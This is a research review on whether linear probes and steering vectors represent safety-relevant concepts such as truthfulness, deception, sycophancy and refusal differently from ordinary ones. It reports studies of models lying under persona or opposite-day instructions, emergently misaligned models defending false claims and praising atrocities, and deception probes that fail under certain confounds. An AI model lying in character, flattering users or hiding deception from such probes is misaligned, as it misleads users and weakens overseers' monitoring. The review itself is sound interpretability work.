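A probe can fail within a single chat as well as on a new dataset. An instruction or the conversation itself can change the role a model is playing, and the probe's direction for a concept may then give the opposite reading. The best-known examples concern truth and ethics, which raises the possibility that only safety-relevant concepts are represented differently depending on the role.

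### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They collected yes-or-no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They filled in both answers to each question and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. They then used logistic regression on 90 percent of the questions to find a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, and kept the other 10 percent for testing.

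They then tracked this direction through a conversation with a margin score, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over all questions. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question contributes 3, or −3 if the scores are swapped. Lowering both scores by 5 leaves the margin at 3, so the margin doesn't register shifts that would make a detector with a fixed threshold misclassify answers.

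In the simplest test, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and gives two wrong answers, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. On held-out questions, the margin fell sharply after the user's announcement and became negative after the two wrong answers. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also flipped. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but with more noise.

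The model may still represent the facts correctly despite these flips. In an ordinary chat, the factual answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained there could learn to predict either. On opposite day the two differ, and the model's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 to 12 percent. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False", and these worked under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. When a model follows an instruction to lie, a probe that predicts its answer will look like a reversed truth probe.

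### A flip that follows the topic

Lampinen and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity by refitting the factuality direction on questions from both an empty chat and opposite day. The new direction had to rank the factual answer higher whether or not the model was supposed to give it. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

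After each conversation, generic questions about science kept a positive margin, but questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", ended with a negative one. For those questions, the direction now ranked the non-factual answers as more factual. The model's replies followed the same pattern. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts stayed at 95 percent.

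The generic questions stayed stable partly because the researchers chose the layer based on how well the direction worked on such questions, including within the test conversations. But the contrast between the two sets of questions appeared in nearly every layer where factuality was readable, so the choice of layer cannot explain the flip.

Several variations point to role as the cause:

- When Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar.
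- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side.
- Science-fiction stories about the same kind of subject had much less effect, even though the model itself appeared to have written them.
- When the user asked the model to review its behaviour in the chakra conversation and it criticised its earlier answers, the margin partly recovered.

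The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller model may follow long conversations less well.

The experiment compares topics within one concept, factuality. It did not follow a direction for an ordinary concept, such as sentiment or formality, through the same conversations, so it does not establish that factuality is more changeable. The scope of each flip matched the scope of the role. Opposite day applied to every question and flipped the representation of generic ones, while the chakra conversation flipped it only for questions about chakras.

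### Default belief and persona belief

If a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat, whether it has lied depends on whether lying is judged against the model's belief or the character's. von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because they define lying relative to the model's default belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked for this belief by sampling five answers to each question and discarding questions where the assistant was wrong. They chose this definition because a user who reads the false claim may be harmed whatever role the model was playing.

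The dataset has 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, covering 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are from the real world, such as an astrologer; five are from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books; and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the persona, for example "You are a staunch flat-earther", but do not tell the model what to answer. Each model answered every question once as the persona and once as the assistant.

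In this form, the system prompt reveals the label, as in the con man example. The researchers therefore built a shared-persona test, which places both answers under the persona's prompt. The flat-earther says in one example that the Earth is round and in another that it is flat, and the probe has to tell the two apart by the answer alone.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama, identifying each probe by its training data.

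| Probe trained on | Each answer under its own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in the model's turn | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
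| The same idea, with PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes minus no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes minus no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
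| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the earlier probes scored about 0.9 with separate prompts and nearly the same under the shared persona. Both were trained on true and false replies to identical prompts, so the prompt never revealed whether a reply was true. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, where the prompt always revealed this, fell below chance under the shared persona.

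Replaying an answer under a prompt that didn't produce it could also make a probe fail. von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing both answers under the assistant's prompt. Most probes then did better than in the shared-persona test, and the "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991. The mismatch between prompt and answer therefore can't explain the failures by itself.

### Three confounds

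The last three columns of the table test for particular confounds. In each test, the correct answer lacks a property that usually accompanies truth.

Post-trained models usually assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones. One test reverses this with a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds of mostly wrong answers, when the model is asked whether 11 is prime, "No" is more probable than "Yes". A probe that tracks probability will therefore score "No" as the truthful answer.

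In the persona belief test, the system prompt introduces Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The probe must rank 42 above 13 despite her belief. Because the model may give either answer, the test separates what the persona believes from what the instructions require.

In one compliance example, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 as a single number in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting one kind of bracket.

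Compliance hurt the earlier probes' performance the most. On Llama, eight of the nine versions scored below chance on it, and the ninth completely reversed its ranking on persona belief. The compliance confound may also explain why the default deception probe flagged the Boeing spokesperson's truthful answer as deceptive.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in affirmative and negated form. They added questions with a forced answer, for example an instruction to always answer "No" followed by a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data included both replies and labelled "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction and the model considers it very unlikely.

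This probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounds in all three models. The researchers point out that they designed its training data to remove exactly these confounds, so the persona results are better evidence. Under the shared persona, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. All three models carry a linear signal for default belief while playing a character who denies that belief, and most of the earlier probes did not detect this signal because of how they were trained.

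Reading the original truth probe at the marker that ends the reply, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised its score with separate prompts from 0.628 to 0.900, but raised the compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. Adding the forced answers raised the compliance score to 1.000, which supports the view that the data caused the low compliance scores.

The three confounds do not fully explain the results. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona. The model may have answered the question as the character, since a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round has lied by the persona's own standards. But the same probe ranked Nora's answers correctly, so this cannot fully explain the low score either.

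The new probe's success seems to conflict with the flips that Lampinen and colleagues found, especially since both groups tested Gemma 3 27B and added reversed answers to their training data. The results may differ because the new probe was tested with a short persona prompt and a single question, while Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations in which the model had already committed to unusual claims. Even with short prompts, the new probe scored only 0.693 for the wizard persona on Gemma 3. Testing it on the chakra conversation would show whether better training data are enough to prevent the flips.

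### Probes in persona coordinates

Another remedy is to restrict a probe to the parts of an activation that distinguish personas. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers some support for this idea, using artificial data from four agents performing made-up operations. Probes for truthfulness worked better on unfamiliar operations when the training data contained a truthful persona. Without one, the probes' results varied much more, possibly because nothing linked truthfulness on one operation to truthfulness on another.

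In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) applied this idea to Llama 3.2-3B. They asked the model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and averaged its activations for each character. They then ran PCA on these averages and kept the first three directions. They projected each example from a deception dataset onto those directions and trained a probe on the three resulting numbers instead of the full activation.

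These probes transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets, though some lost accuracy when the training and test data came from the same source. Sycophancy probes also improved, especially between two groups of datasets where transfer had been poor. The first direction cleanly separated honest from deceptive characters, but this is weak evidence of a natural deception axis because the researchers had picked the characters to differ in honesty.

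Cutting thousands of dimensions to three also makes a probe less likely to learn the quirks of a dataset. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared the persona directions with random directions and with the main directions of each dataset. They did not test an ordinary trait such as formality. Personas such as lawyers, poets and teenagers would define coordinates for formality in the same way, and formality probes might also transfer better when limited to those coordinates. If so, persona coordinates would help with any trait that varies between speakers.

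### When fine-tuning changes the role

Prompting a model to play a role may leave its internal representation of what is true mostly unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared several ways of giving a model a historical persona. For Darwin, they wrote false statements he would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and false statements on the same topics that he would have rejected. They scored each statement with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones.

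Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a persona's answers raised the scores of statements the persona believed by only 0.05. System prompts also had little effect, although the model adopted the prompted identity every time. Training a written character description into the model, a more thorough method, raised the scores by 0.12. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. It raised the scores of false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities by 0.28.

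How often the models defended false claims partly matched the changes in their probe scores. When a user objected to a false claim, the fine-tuned personas defended it 14 percent of the time, while the emergently misaligned model did so 56 percent of the time. The character-trained model defended its claims about 62 percent of the time, even though its probe scores changed less.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from the chakra conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, where the model might represent a claim without endorsing it, but they report similar results when the statements are in the model's turn. A long conversation may change more than a persona prompt does, or the yes-or-no probe may respond more to what the model is about to defend. Testing the same statements with both probes before and after the same conversation could distinguish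 these explanations.

The strongest evidence for a persona representation shared across different kinds of training also comes from emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, cite 2025 work by Soligo and colleagues as evidence that the linear representations of emergent misalignment converge across fine-tuning domains. In their own tests on four open models, training on bad medical, legal or security advice strengthened sparse features for jailbreak personas, manipulation, role-play and sarcasm, and weakened features for refusal and the assistant's identity. The changes included ordinary concepts such as sarcasm, and most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment.

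In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for this structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code and sports. Nadaf then measured how much these subspaces overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical, and repeated the procedure for the style and topic of the response.

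| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Persona subspaces from different domains | 0.513 |
| Style subspaces from different domains | 0.801 |
| Random subspaces | 0.0008 |
| Shared persona subspace with shared style subspace | 0.182 |
| Shared persona subspace with shared topic subspace | 0.097 |

This is one of the few tests to apply the same procedure to a safety-relevant concept and an ordinary one. The persona subspace transferred between domains far better than chance, but the style subspace transferred even better. Nadaf argues that the comparison favours style, because formal language looks much the same in medicine and in code, while recklessness takes different forms. Some of the overlap between domains, for either persona or style, could also come from the wording of the prompts, since only the prompt differed between the two passes.

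The interventions are stronger evidence. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the share at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers, while a random vector of equal length produced none.

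However, removing the persona subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked learning from the data more generally. Removing it from a misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Removing the style subspace during training would be a better control than removing a random one, because style, like persona, probably accounts for much more of the activations than random directions. The persona subspace also came from a post-trained model, so it could have formed during either pretraining or post-training.

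### What an ordinary control would have to show

Testing the claim that safety-relevant concepts depend more on role requires putting an ordinary concept, such as sentiment, through an equally drastic change of role. On opposite day, the sentiment probe should read the text of a review, and a matching truth probe should read the text of a statement. A probe on the model's "Yes" or "No" to "Is this review positive?" would again measure whether the answer is factual. Both probes need the same model, token position and method of choosing layers. If the model reversed its answers about both the reviews and the statements, but only the truth direction flipped, that would be good evidence of a difference.

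*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* meets part of this standard. Its 3,536 matched positive and negative texts cover four tones and four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between the representations of positive and negative texts about new events had a median cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with the direction found on the training events.

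That high cosine is limited evidence that sentiment is stable, because the training direction was already an average over the same eight tones and audiences. For individual pairs of texts, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared difference, and some of the remainder depended on tone and audience. Switching from formal to casual English is also a much milder change than switching from an assistant to a flat-earther. A sentiment test comparable to the truth experiments would need a speaker who enjoys what others dislike, so that "the soup was stone cold" becomes praise.

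Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this kind of reversal in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from these choices how much each model favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict those estimates. They then applied the same probe to safety-relevant and ordinary topics while changing the persona.

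On Gemma, the probe normally scored harmless responses 4.52 points above harmful ones, but under an evil persona it scored harmful responses 1.15 points higher. A persona who lies compulsively also reversed the probe's scores for true and false statements. The scores changed for ordinary subjects too. When the researchers told a model that it loved or hated a subject such as cheese, the changes in the probe's scores for related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices.

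The evil persona reversed the gap between harmful and harmless responses on Gemma but only narrowed it on Qwen. Political claims reversed cleanly between Democratic and Republican personas on Qwen but not on Gemma. Whether the representation of a subject reverses therefore depends on the model as well as on the subject's connection with safety.

Gilg and colleagues measured preference, so their results concern how the model values cheese or harm in a given role, not how it represents them. A model playing a character who hates cheese still has to recognise a question about cheese. Their findings suggest that the model's stance changes with its role, for both harmful and ordinary subjects. This could be tested by tracking two ordinary directions in the conversations that reversed the factuality direction, one for a property of the text, such as tense, and one for an attitude of the speaker,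 such as liking a food. If only the attitude direction flipped along with factuality, sensitivity to role would be a property of speaker-related concepts in general. If neither flipped, the case for treating safety-relevant concepts as different would be much stronger.

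## Steering both kinds of concept

Several steering studies come closer than the work on probes to comparing safety-relevant and ordinary concepts directly, because they apply one procedure to dozens of concepts in one model. They derive a vector for deception and a vector for talking like a pirate from the same sort of prompts, add each at the same layer, and use the same judge to score what the model writes. A concept can therefore score badly in these studies even when a probe detects it perfectly.

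### Fifty behaviours on one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. These included misalignment behaviours (such as deception, manipulation and power seeking), personality traits, personas (such as pirates and vegan advocates), public figures (such as Marie Curie) and style cues (such as capital letters). For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that did not, combined them with 20 questions, and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. As a baseline, they told the unsteered model to behave that way.

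| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style cues varied widely. Double spacing steered well, while capital letters often did worse than under prompting.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. On this account, misalignment and neuroticism both count as dispositions.

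Their results don't fit together well. In the experiment on steering strength, they write that personality traits and misalignment behaviours "peak lower and decay earlier" than archetypes and style cues. Later they call misalignment behaviours "among the most steerable traits". This is partly because the later ranking is by improvement over prompting, and misalignment has the lowest prompting score in the table, which leaves it the most room to improve. But personality traits also score almost 24 points above archetypes in absolute terms in the same table. It is hard to see which steering strengths would produce that result if personality traits both peak lower and decay earlier.

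Steering also badly damaged the relevance and coherence of the answers. Average relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines (Llama and a GPT-4 model), and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. This matters most for hallucination, where steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. A model that no longer follows the question tends to make things up, and a judge looking for hallucination may well count that as successful steering. The judge would not mistake the same rambling for Marie Curie. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the hallucination score comes from damage alone.

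### Formatting, conversation and persona

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used a stricter definition of success, which required a steered reply to both show the concept and answer the prompt coherently. They tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts in three small models, with up to 45 steering strengths, and generated 1.42 million replies. They wrote their own concepts because many in AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, were too specific to suit a wide range of prompts.

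The list has three equal groups of concepts. Low-level concepts concern the form of the text, such as emojis or capitals. Mid-level concepts are moves in a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning. High-level concepts cover persona, topic and overall framing. The table gives success rates in percent for two kinds of steering vector, one computed from the difference of means and the other taken from the weights of a linear probe.

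| Model | Vector | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | difference of means | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | probe | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | difference of means | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | probe | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | difference of means | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | probe | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

Formatting concepts succeeded about half as often as the others in every row. All the rates are low, apparently because they average over every strength, including many that are too weak or too strong. The averaging also makes the rates hard to interpret. Suppose one concept works on every prompt at 5 of the 45 strengths, and another works on half the prompts at 20 of them. The first has a success rate of 11 percent and the second 22 percent, but the first is easier to steer if the strength can be tuned. Formatting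 concepts may therefore work over a narrower range of strengths without being harder to steer at their best strength.

The grouping is by abstraction, so it does not separate safety-relevant concepts from ordinary ones. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations during the first few tokens of a steered reply, to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. On concepts absent from its training data, its F1 averaged over the three outcomes was about 0.7, so steering evidently fails in similar ways for many different concepts. Training the classifier only on ordinary concepts and testing it on deception or harm would show whether steering fails in the same ways for those too.

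### Granularity

A steering vector is an average over many examples, and it will be a poor compromise if the concept points in a different direction in each one. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure this with a quantity they call granularity. For each of 20 concepts, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. Granularity is

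G = γ / A,

where γ is the average cosine similarity between difference vectors that share a question but come from different prompt pairs, and A is the average over all pairs of difference vectors. They average G over the layers.

Suppose the five prompt pairs all give the same direction for any one question, so γ is 1, but the directions for any two different questions have a cosine of 0.5. About 99.2 percent of all pairs of vectors come from different questions, so A is 0.008 × 1 + 0.992 × 0.5, or 0.504, and G is about 2. If the direction were the same for every question, G would be 1.

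G can also fall below 1 when the wording of the prompts matters more than the question. The vectors compared in γ always come from different prompt pairs, while a fifth of the comparisons across questions are between vectors from the same pair. A low G may therefore reflect inconsistent prompts rather than a stable concept. Hallucination had the lowest granularity of all 20 concepts on both Gemma models, and in each model the vectors from two of its five prompt pairs pointed away from the rest.

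Robertson and colleagues then searched for the best steering layer and strength for each concept in three models. They scored each setting by averaging a judge's ratings for concept expression and coherence. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores and to need more trials to reach 95 percent of those scores.

The abstract gives Pearson correlations of granularity with the number of trials (0.44) and the best score (−0.46). The main text instead gives rank correlations of 0.37 and −0.46, and says each was calculated from the 20 concepts on a single model. The significance levels reported with them are too strong for 20 data points but fit the 60 combinations of model and concept. The published per-concept values give a Pearson correlation of −0.46 between granularity and best score across all 60, which matches the abstract. Within single models, the correlation is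 −0.52 for Gemma 2 2B, −0.46 for Llama 3.3 70B and only −0.17 for Gemma 3 27B. Some of the pooled correlation arises because Gemma 3 has both lower granularity and higher scores than the other two models.

The same values allow a small comparison between the two kinds of concept. Three of the 20 concepts are closely related to safety: evil, hallucinating and sycophantic. Ten make the model bring up a topic or kind of content whatever the question: cooking, economics, cryptography, the sea, darkness, Google, the Golden Gate Bridge, the media, charts and numbers. The other seven are ways of speaking: professional, humorous, hedging, moralising, apathetic, self-deprecating and anthropomorphic. The table shows the average for each group.

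| Group | Granularity: Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Best score: Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to safety (3) | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Topic or content (10) | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 74.5 | 88.6 | 78.3 |
| Manner (7) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 79.3 | 86.1 | 80.8 |

The concepts close to safety fall between manners and topics on granularity in all three models, but their best scores are the lowest of the three groups in every model. Anthropomorphic and self-deprecating replies could also count as safety-relevant, because they contain statements about the model itself. Moving them into the group close to safety doesn't change the order of the groups in any column.

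Three concepts are a very small sample, and their results differ. In a ranking from lowest granularity to highest, hallucinating comes first in two of the three models and third in the other. Sycophantic comes ninth or tenth, and evil comes between fourteenth and eighteenth, close to the Golden Gate Bridge. Evil also has the lowest best score of all 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, which accounts for much of the gap.

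The judge also accounts for some of the gap. Robertson and colleagues scored ordinary prompting on Gemma 3 27B as well, and the judge gave sycophantic replies only 60 for coherence even when they came from prompting. Compared with prompting, steering scored 1.0 points higher on the concepts close to safety, 3.4 higher on manners and 0.4 lower on topics, so the concepts close to safety are no longer last. The same comparison would be useful for the other two models, where the gap in best scores is much larger.

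### Does separation predict steering?

Evidence conflicts on whether the vector between examples with and without a behaviour steers better when a model separates those examples more clearly, though it seems natural that it would.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that datasets were easier to steer when the activations for their two classes were better separated, and when their individual difference vectors pointed in similar directions. They tested Llama 2 7B at layer 13 on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a chat model's personality, its political and ethical views, and potentially dangerous behaviours. To measure separation, they projected the activations onto the line between the two class averages and calculated d′, the distance between the averages divided by the typical spread within a class.

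Even so, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Changing the format of the training prompts often changed the vector's direction a great deal but had little effect on which datasets were steerable. The problem therefore seems to lie in how the model represents the behaviour, not in the prompts. Braun and colleagues did not compare the datasets about dangerous behaviour with the rest.

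Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. It is unclear which measure of separation they used, because they describe it in one place as a gap between activations and in another as a gap between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples.

If they did use activations, one difference is that they apparently did not divide the gap between the averages by the spread. A behaviour whose two class averages are 2 apart with a spread of 0.5 has a d′ of 4, while one whose averages are 4 apart with a spread of 4 has a d′ of 1. The second has the larger raw gap, although its classes overlap heavily. This probably isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same 36 datasets, shows that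 the more steerable datasets also tended to have larger raw differences between paired activations, so a raw measure might have worked there as well.

The outcome measures differ more. Braun and colleagues measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between two given answers, relative to no steering. Bas and Novak scored free text for the trait, without subtracting the unsteered model's score. A chat model is probably agreeable without steering, so agreeableness could score highly even with a poor vector. Subtracting this baseline and recomputing both measures of separation on the 50 behaviours would be an easy way to narrow the disagreement.

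Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a deeper reason for the conflict in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and a steering vector for one concept always includes parts of others. For each input, they describe a cylinder whose axis runs from the current activation to one that would express the concept fluently. A real steering vector deviates from this axis, and whether the deviation helps or hinders steering depends on its direction around the axis. According to their theory, researchers can estimate the size of the deviation in advance but not whether it will help.

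This could explain why steering fails on individual questions even in datasets where it works on average. It explains the conflict between the two studies less well, because both correlate averages over many prompts, and unpredictable effects on single prompts should mostly cancel out in those averages. Under this theory, overlap also affects ordinary concepts such as cooking as much as it affects deception.

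### Output alignment

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a different predictor, based on whether a concept's direction points towards the words the model should say. Billa measures this with the logit lens, which converts an activation from an earlier layer into word probabilities by applying the model's final step to it. If the correct next word is ranked most likely for a high share of prompts, the concept is output-aligned at that layer.

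A direction can separate two concepts without steering the model's answer, as a toy model with two coordinates shows. Suppose the final step gives "Paris" a score equal to the second coordinate and "London" the negative of it. At some early layer, Paris prompts have the activation (1, 0) and London prompts have (−1, 0). A linear probe separates them perfectly, but adding their difference, (2, 0), changes neither word's score if later layers pass the added vector along unchanged. If the difference were (0, 2), adding it would raise the score of "Paris" and lower that of "London".

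Real models behaved much like this. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe classified five families of factual and verbal tasks, such as capital cities and arithmetic, with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer. Output alignment was zero for roughly the first two thirds of the network, and steering worked only in the late layers where output alignment appeared. Across 24 families of paired words, a family's peak output alignment had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect, depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from families that score about zero on both measures. Among families with some output alignment, the correlation stayed high in the larger models but fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B.

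One of the families contrasts dangerous things with safe ones. In Gemma-2-2B, its output alignment was 0.000, and steering changed the probability of the target word by 0.001. The figures were 0.411 and 0.198 for Europe against Asia, and 0.131 and 0.019 for positive against negative sentiment. Ancient against modern and natural against artificial were also at zero, so danger did not stand out. Whether an object is dangerous is also a plain fact about the world, so this family provides little evidence about whether a model recognises a harmful request.

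Refusal seems to respond to steering differently from facts. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.988 at the middle layer, and steering was effective from that layer onwards. Billa uses this to explain why the common practice of steering at the middle layer works for refusal but fails for facts. Separability cannot be the reason, though, because the factual families were also highly separable at the middle layer and steering them there still failed. The refusal and factual results also come from different models, and Billa did not measure refusal with the logit lens.

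OLMo-2-1B-Instruct allows a somewhat closer comparison because it is similar in size to the Llama model and also has 16 layers. Adding a vector for "Paris" to prompts about London had no effect at layer 8 but changed the answers at layer 13. The recommended layer for refusal in Llama was also 13, but steering already worked at layer 8. So the two concepts may really differ in where steering starts to work.

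The type of output is the most likely reason that steering works from an earlier layer for refusal than for naming Paris. Naming Paris requires one particular word, while a refusal can begin in many ways and continues over a whole reply, which gives later layers more opportunity to act on the change. Answering in French or writing formally also continues over a whole reply. If those behaviours can be steered from the middle layer in the same model, the earlier effect is not specific to safety.

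### Steering one form of sycophancy

These studies all treat each behaviour as one thing. Robertson and colleagues, for instance, define sycophancy as both praising users and agreeing with them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether praise and agreement are a single behaviour. They distinguished sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim even though it can give the right answer, from sycophantic praise and from genuine agreement with a true claim. Genuine agreement serves as an ordinary control, since the model also agrees with the user but for a harmless reason.

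The test questions were simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and a difference-of-means probe separated the two almost perfectly. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. In the steering tests, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement or praise, or subtracting the one for genuine agreement, strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other two nearly unchanged. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

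There is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. The unsteered model hardly ever agreed with false claims, so there was room for agreement to increase, but steering towards praise did not increase it.

The steering evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement have separate mechanisms is much weaker. Half of the users' claims were true, and the unsteered model agreed with nearly all of those, so genuine agreement was already at its maximum, while sycophantic agreement was near zero. Suppose the model had only one direction for agreeing with the user. Adding it would raise only sycophantic agreement, and subtracting it would lower only genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues report these same results as evidence of separate mechanisms. A similar ceiling effect made different refusal directions look alike.

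Other results do support a distinction. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the steering effects persist after they remove the other behaviours' directions from a vector, and that the separation also holds in untemplated conversations over several turns. But the two kinds of agreement differ by design in whether the answer is true. A model that represented agreement and truth along separate directions would show the same split in the later layers without representing sycophancy as such. Steering with a truth direction fitted on plain statements would test this. If it reduced agreement with false claims as much as the sycophancy direction did, separate directions for agreement and truth would be enough to explain the split.

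When a study compares many concepts, its steering score for "sycophancy" therefore depends on which form of sycophancy the prompts bring out. Ordinary labels may also combine separate concepts. Politeness, for example, includes thanking, apologising and softening criticism, but none of these studies steered those separately.

### Abstraction or safety relevance

Abstraction explains some of the results better than safety relevance does. Formatting steered worst in Fan and colleagues' study, while personality, which is both abstract and ordinary, steered best in Bas and Novak's. Robertson and colleagues describe concepts with high granularity as specific and hard to steer, and those with low granularity as abstract and easier to steer. In their data, ordinary manners of speaking had lower granularity than topics in every model.

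But the studies don't agree on what counts as abstract. Fan and colleagues put topics, such as mentioning machine learning, in their most abstract group, while Robertson and colleagues treat topics as specific. Bas and Novak rank public figures as the most complex behaviours, and steering worked worst on them. A better description might be that steering works for tendencies that can appear in almost any reply, and works less well when the reply needs particular content or has to follow an exact rule. For example, it is easier to make an answer about tax law cheerful than to fit the Golden Gate Bridge into it. This description fits most of the results, except those for cryptography, which had low granularity in all three models.

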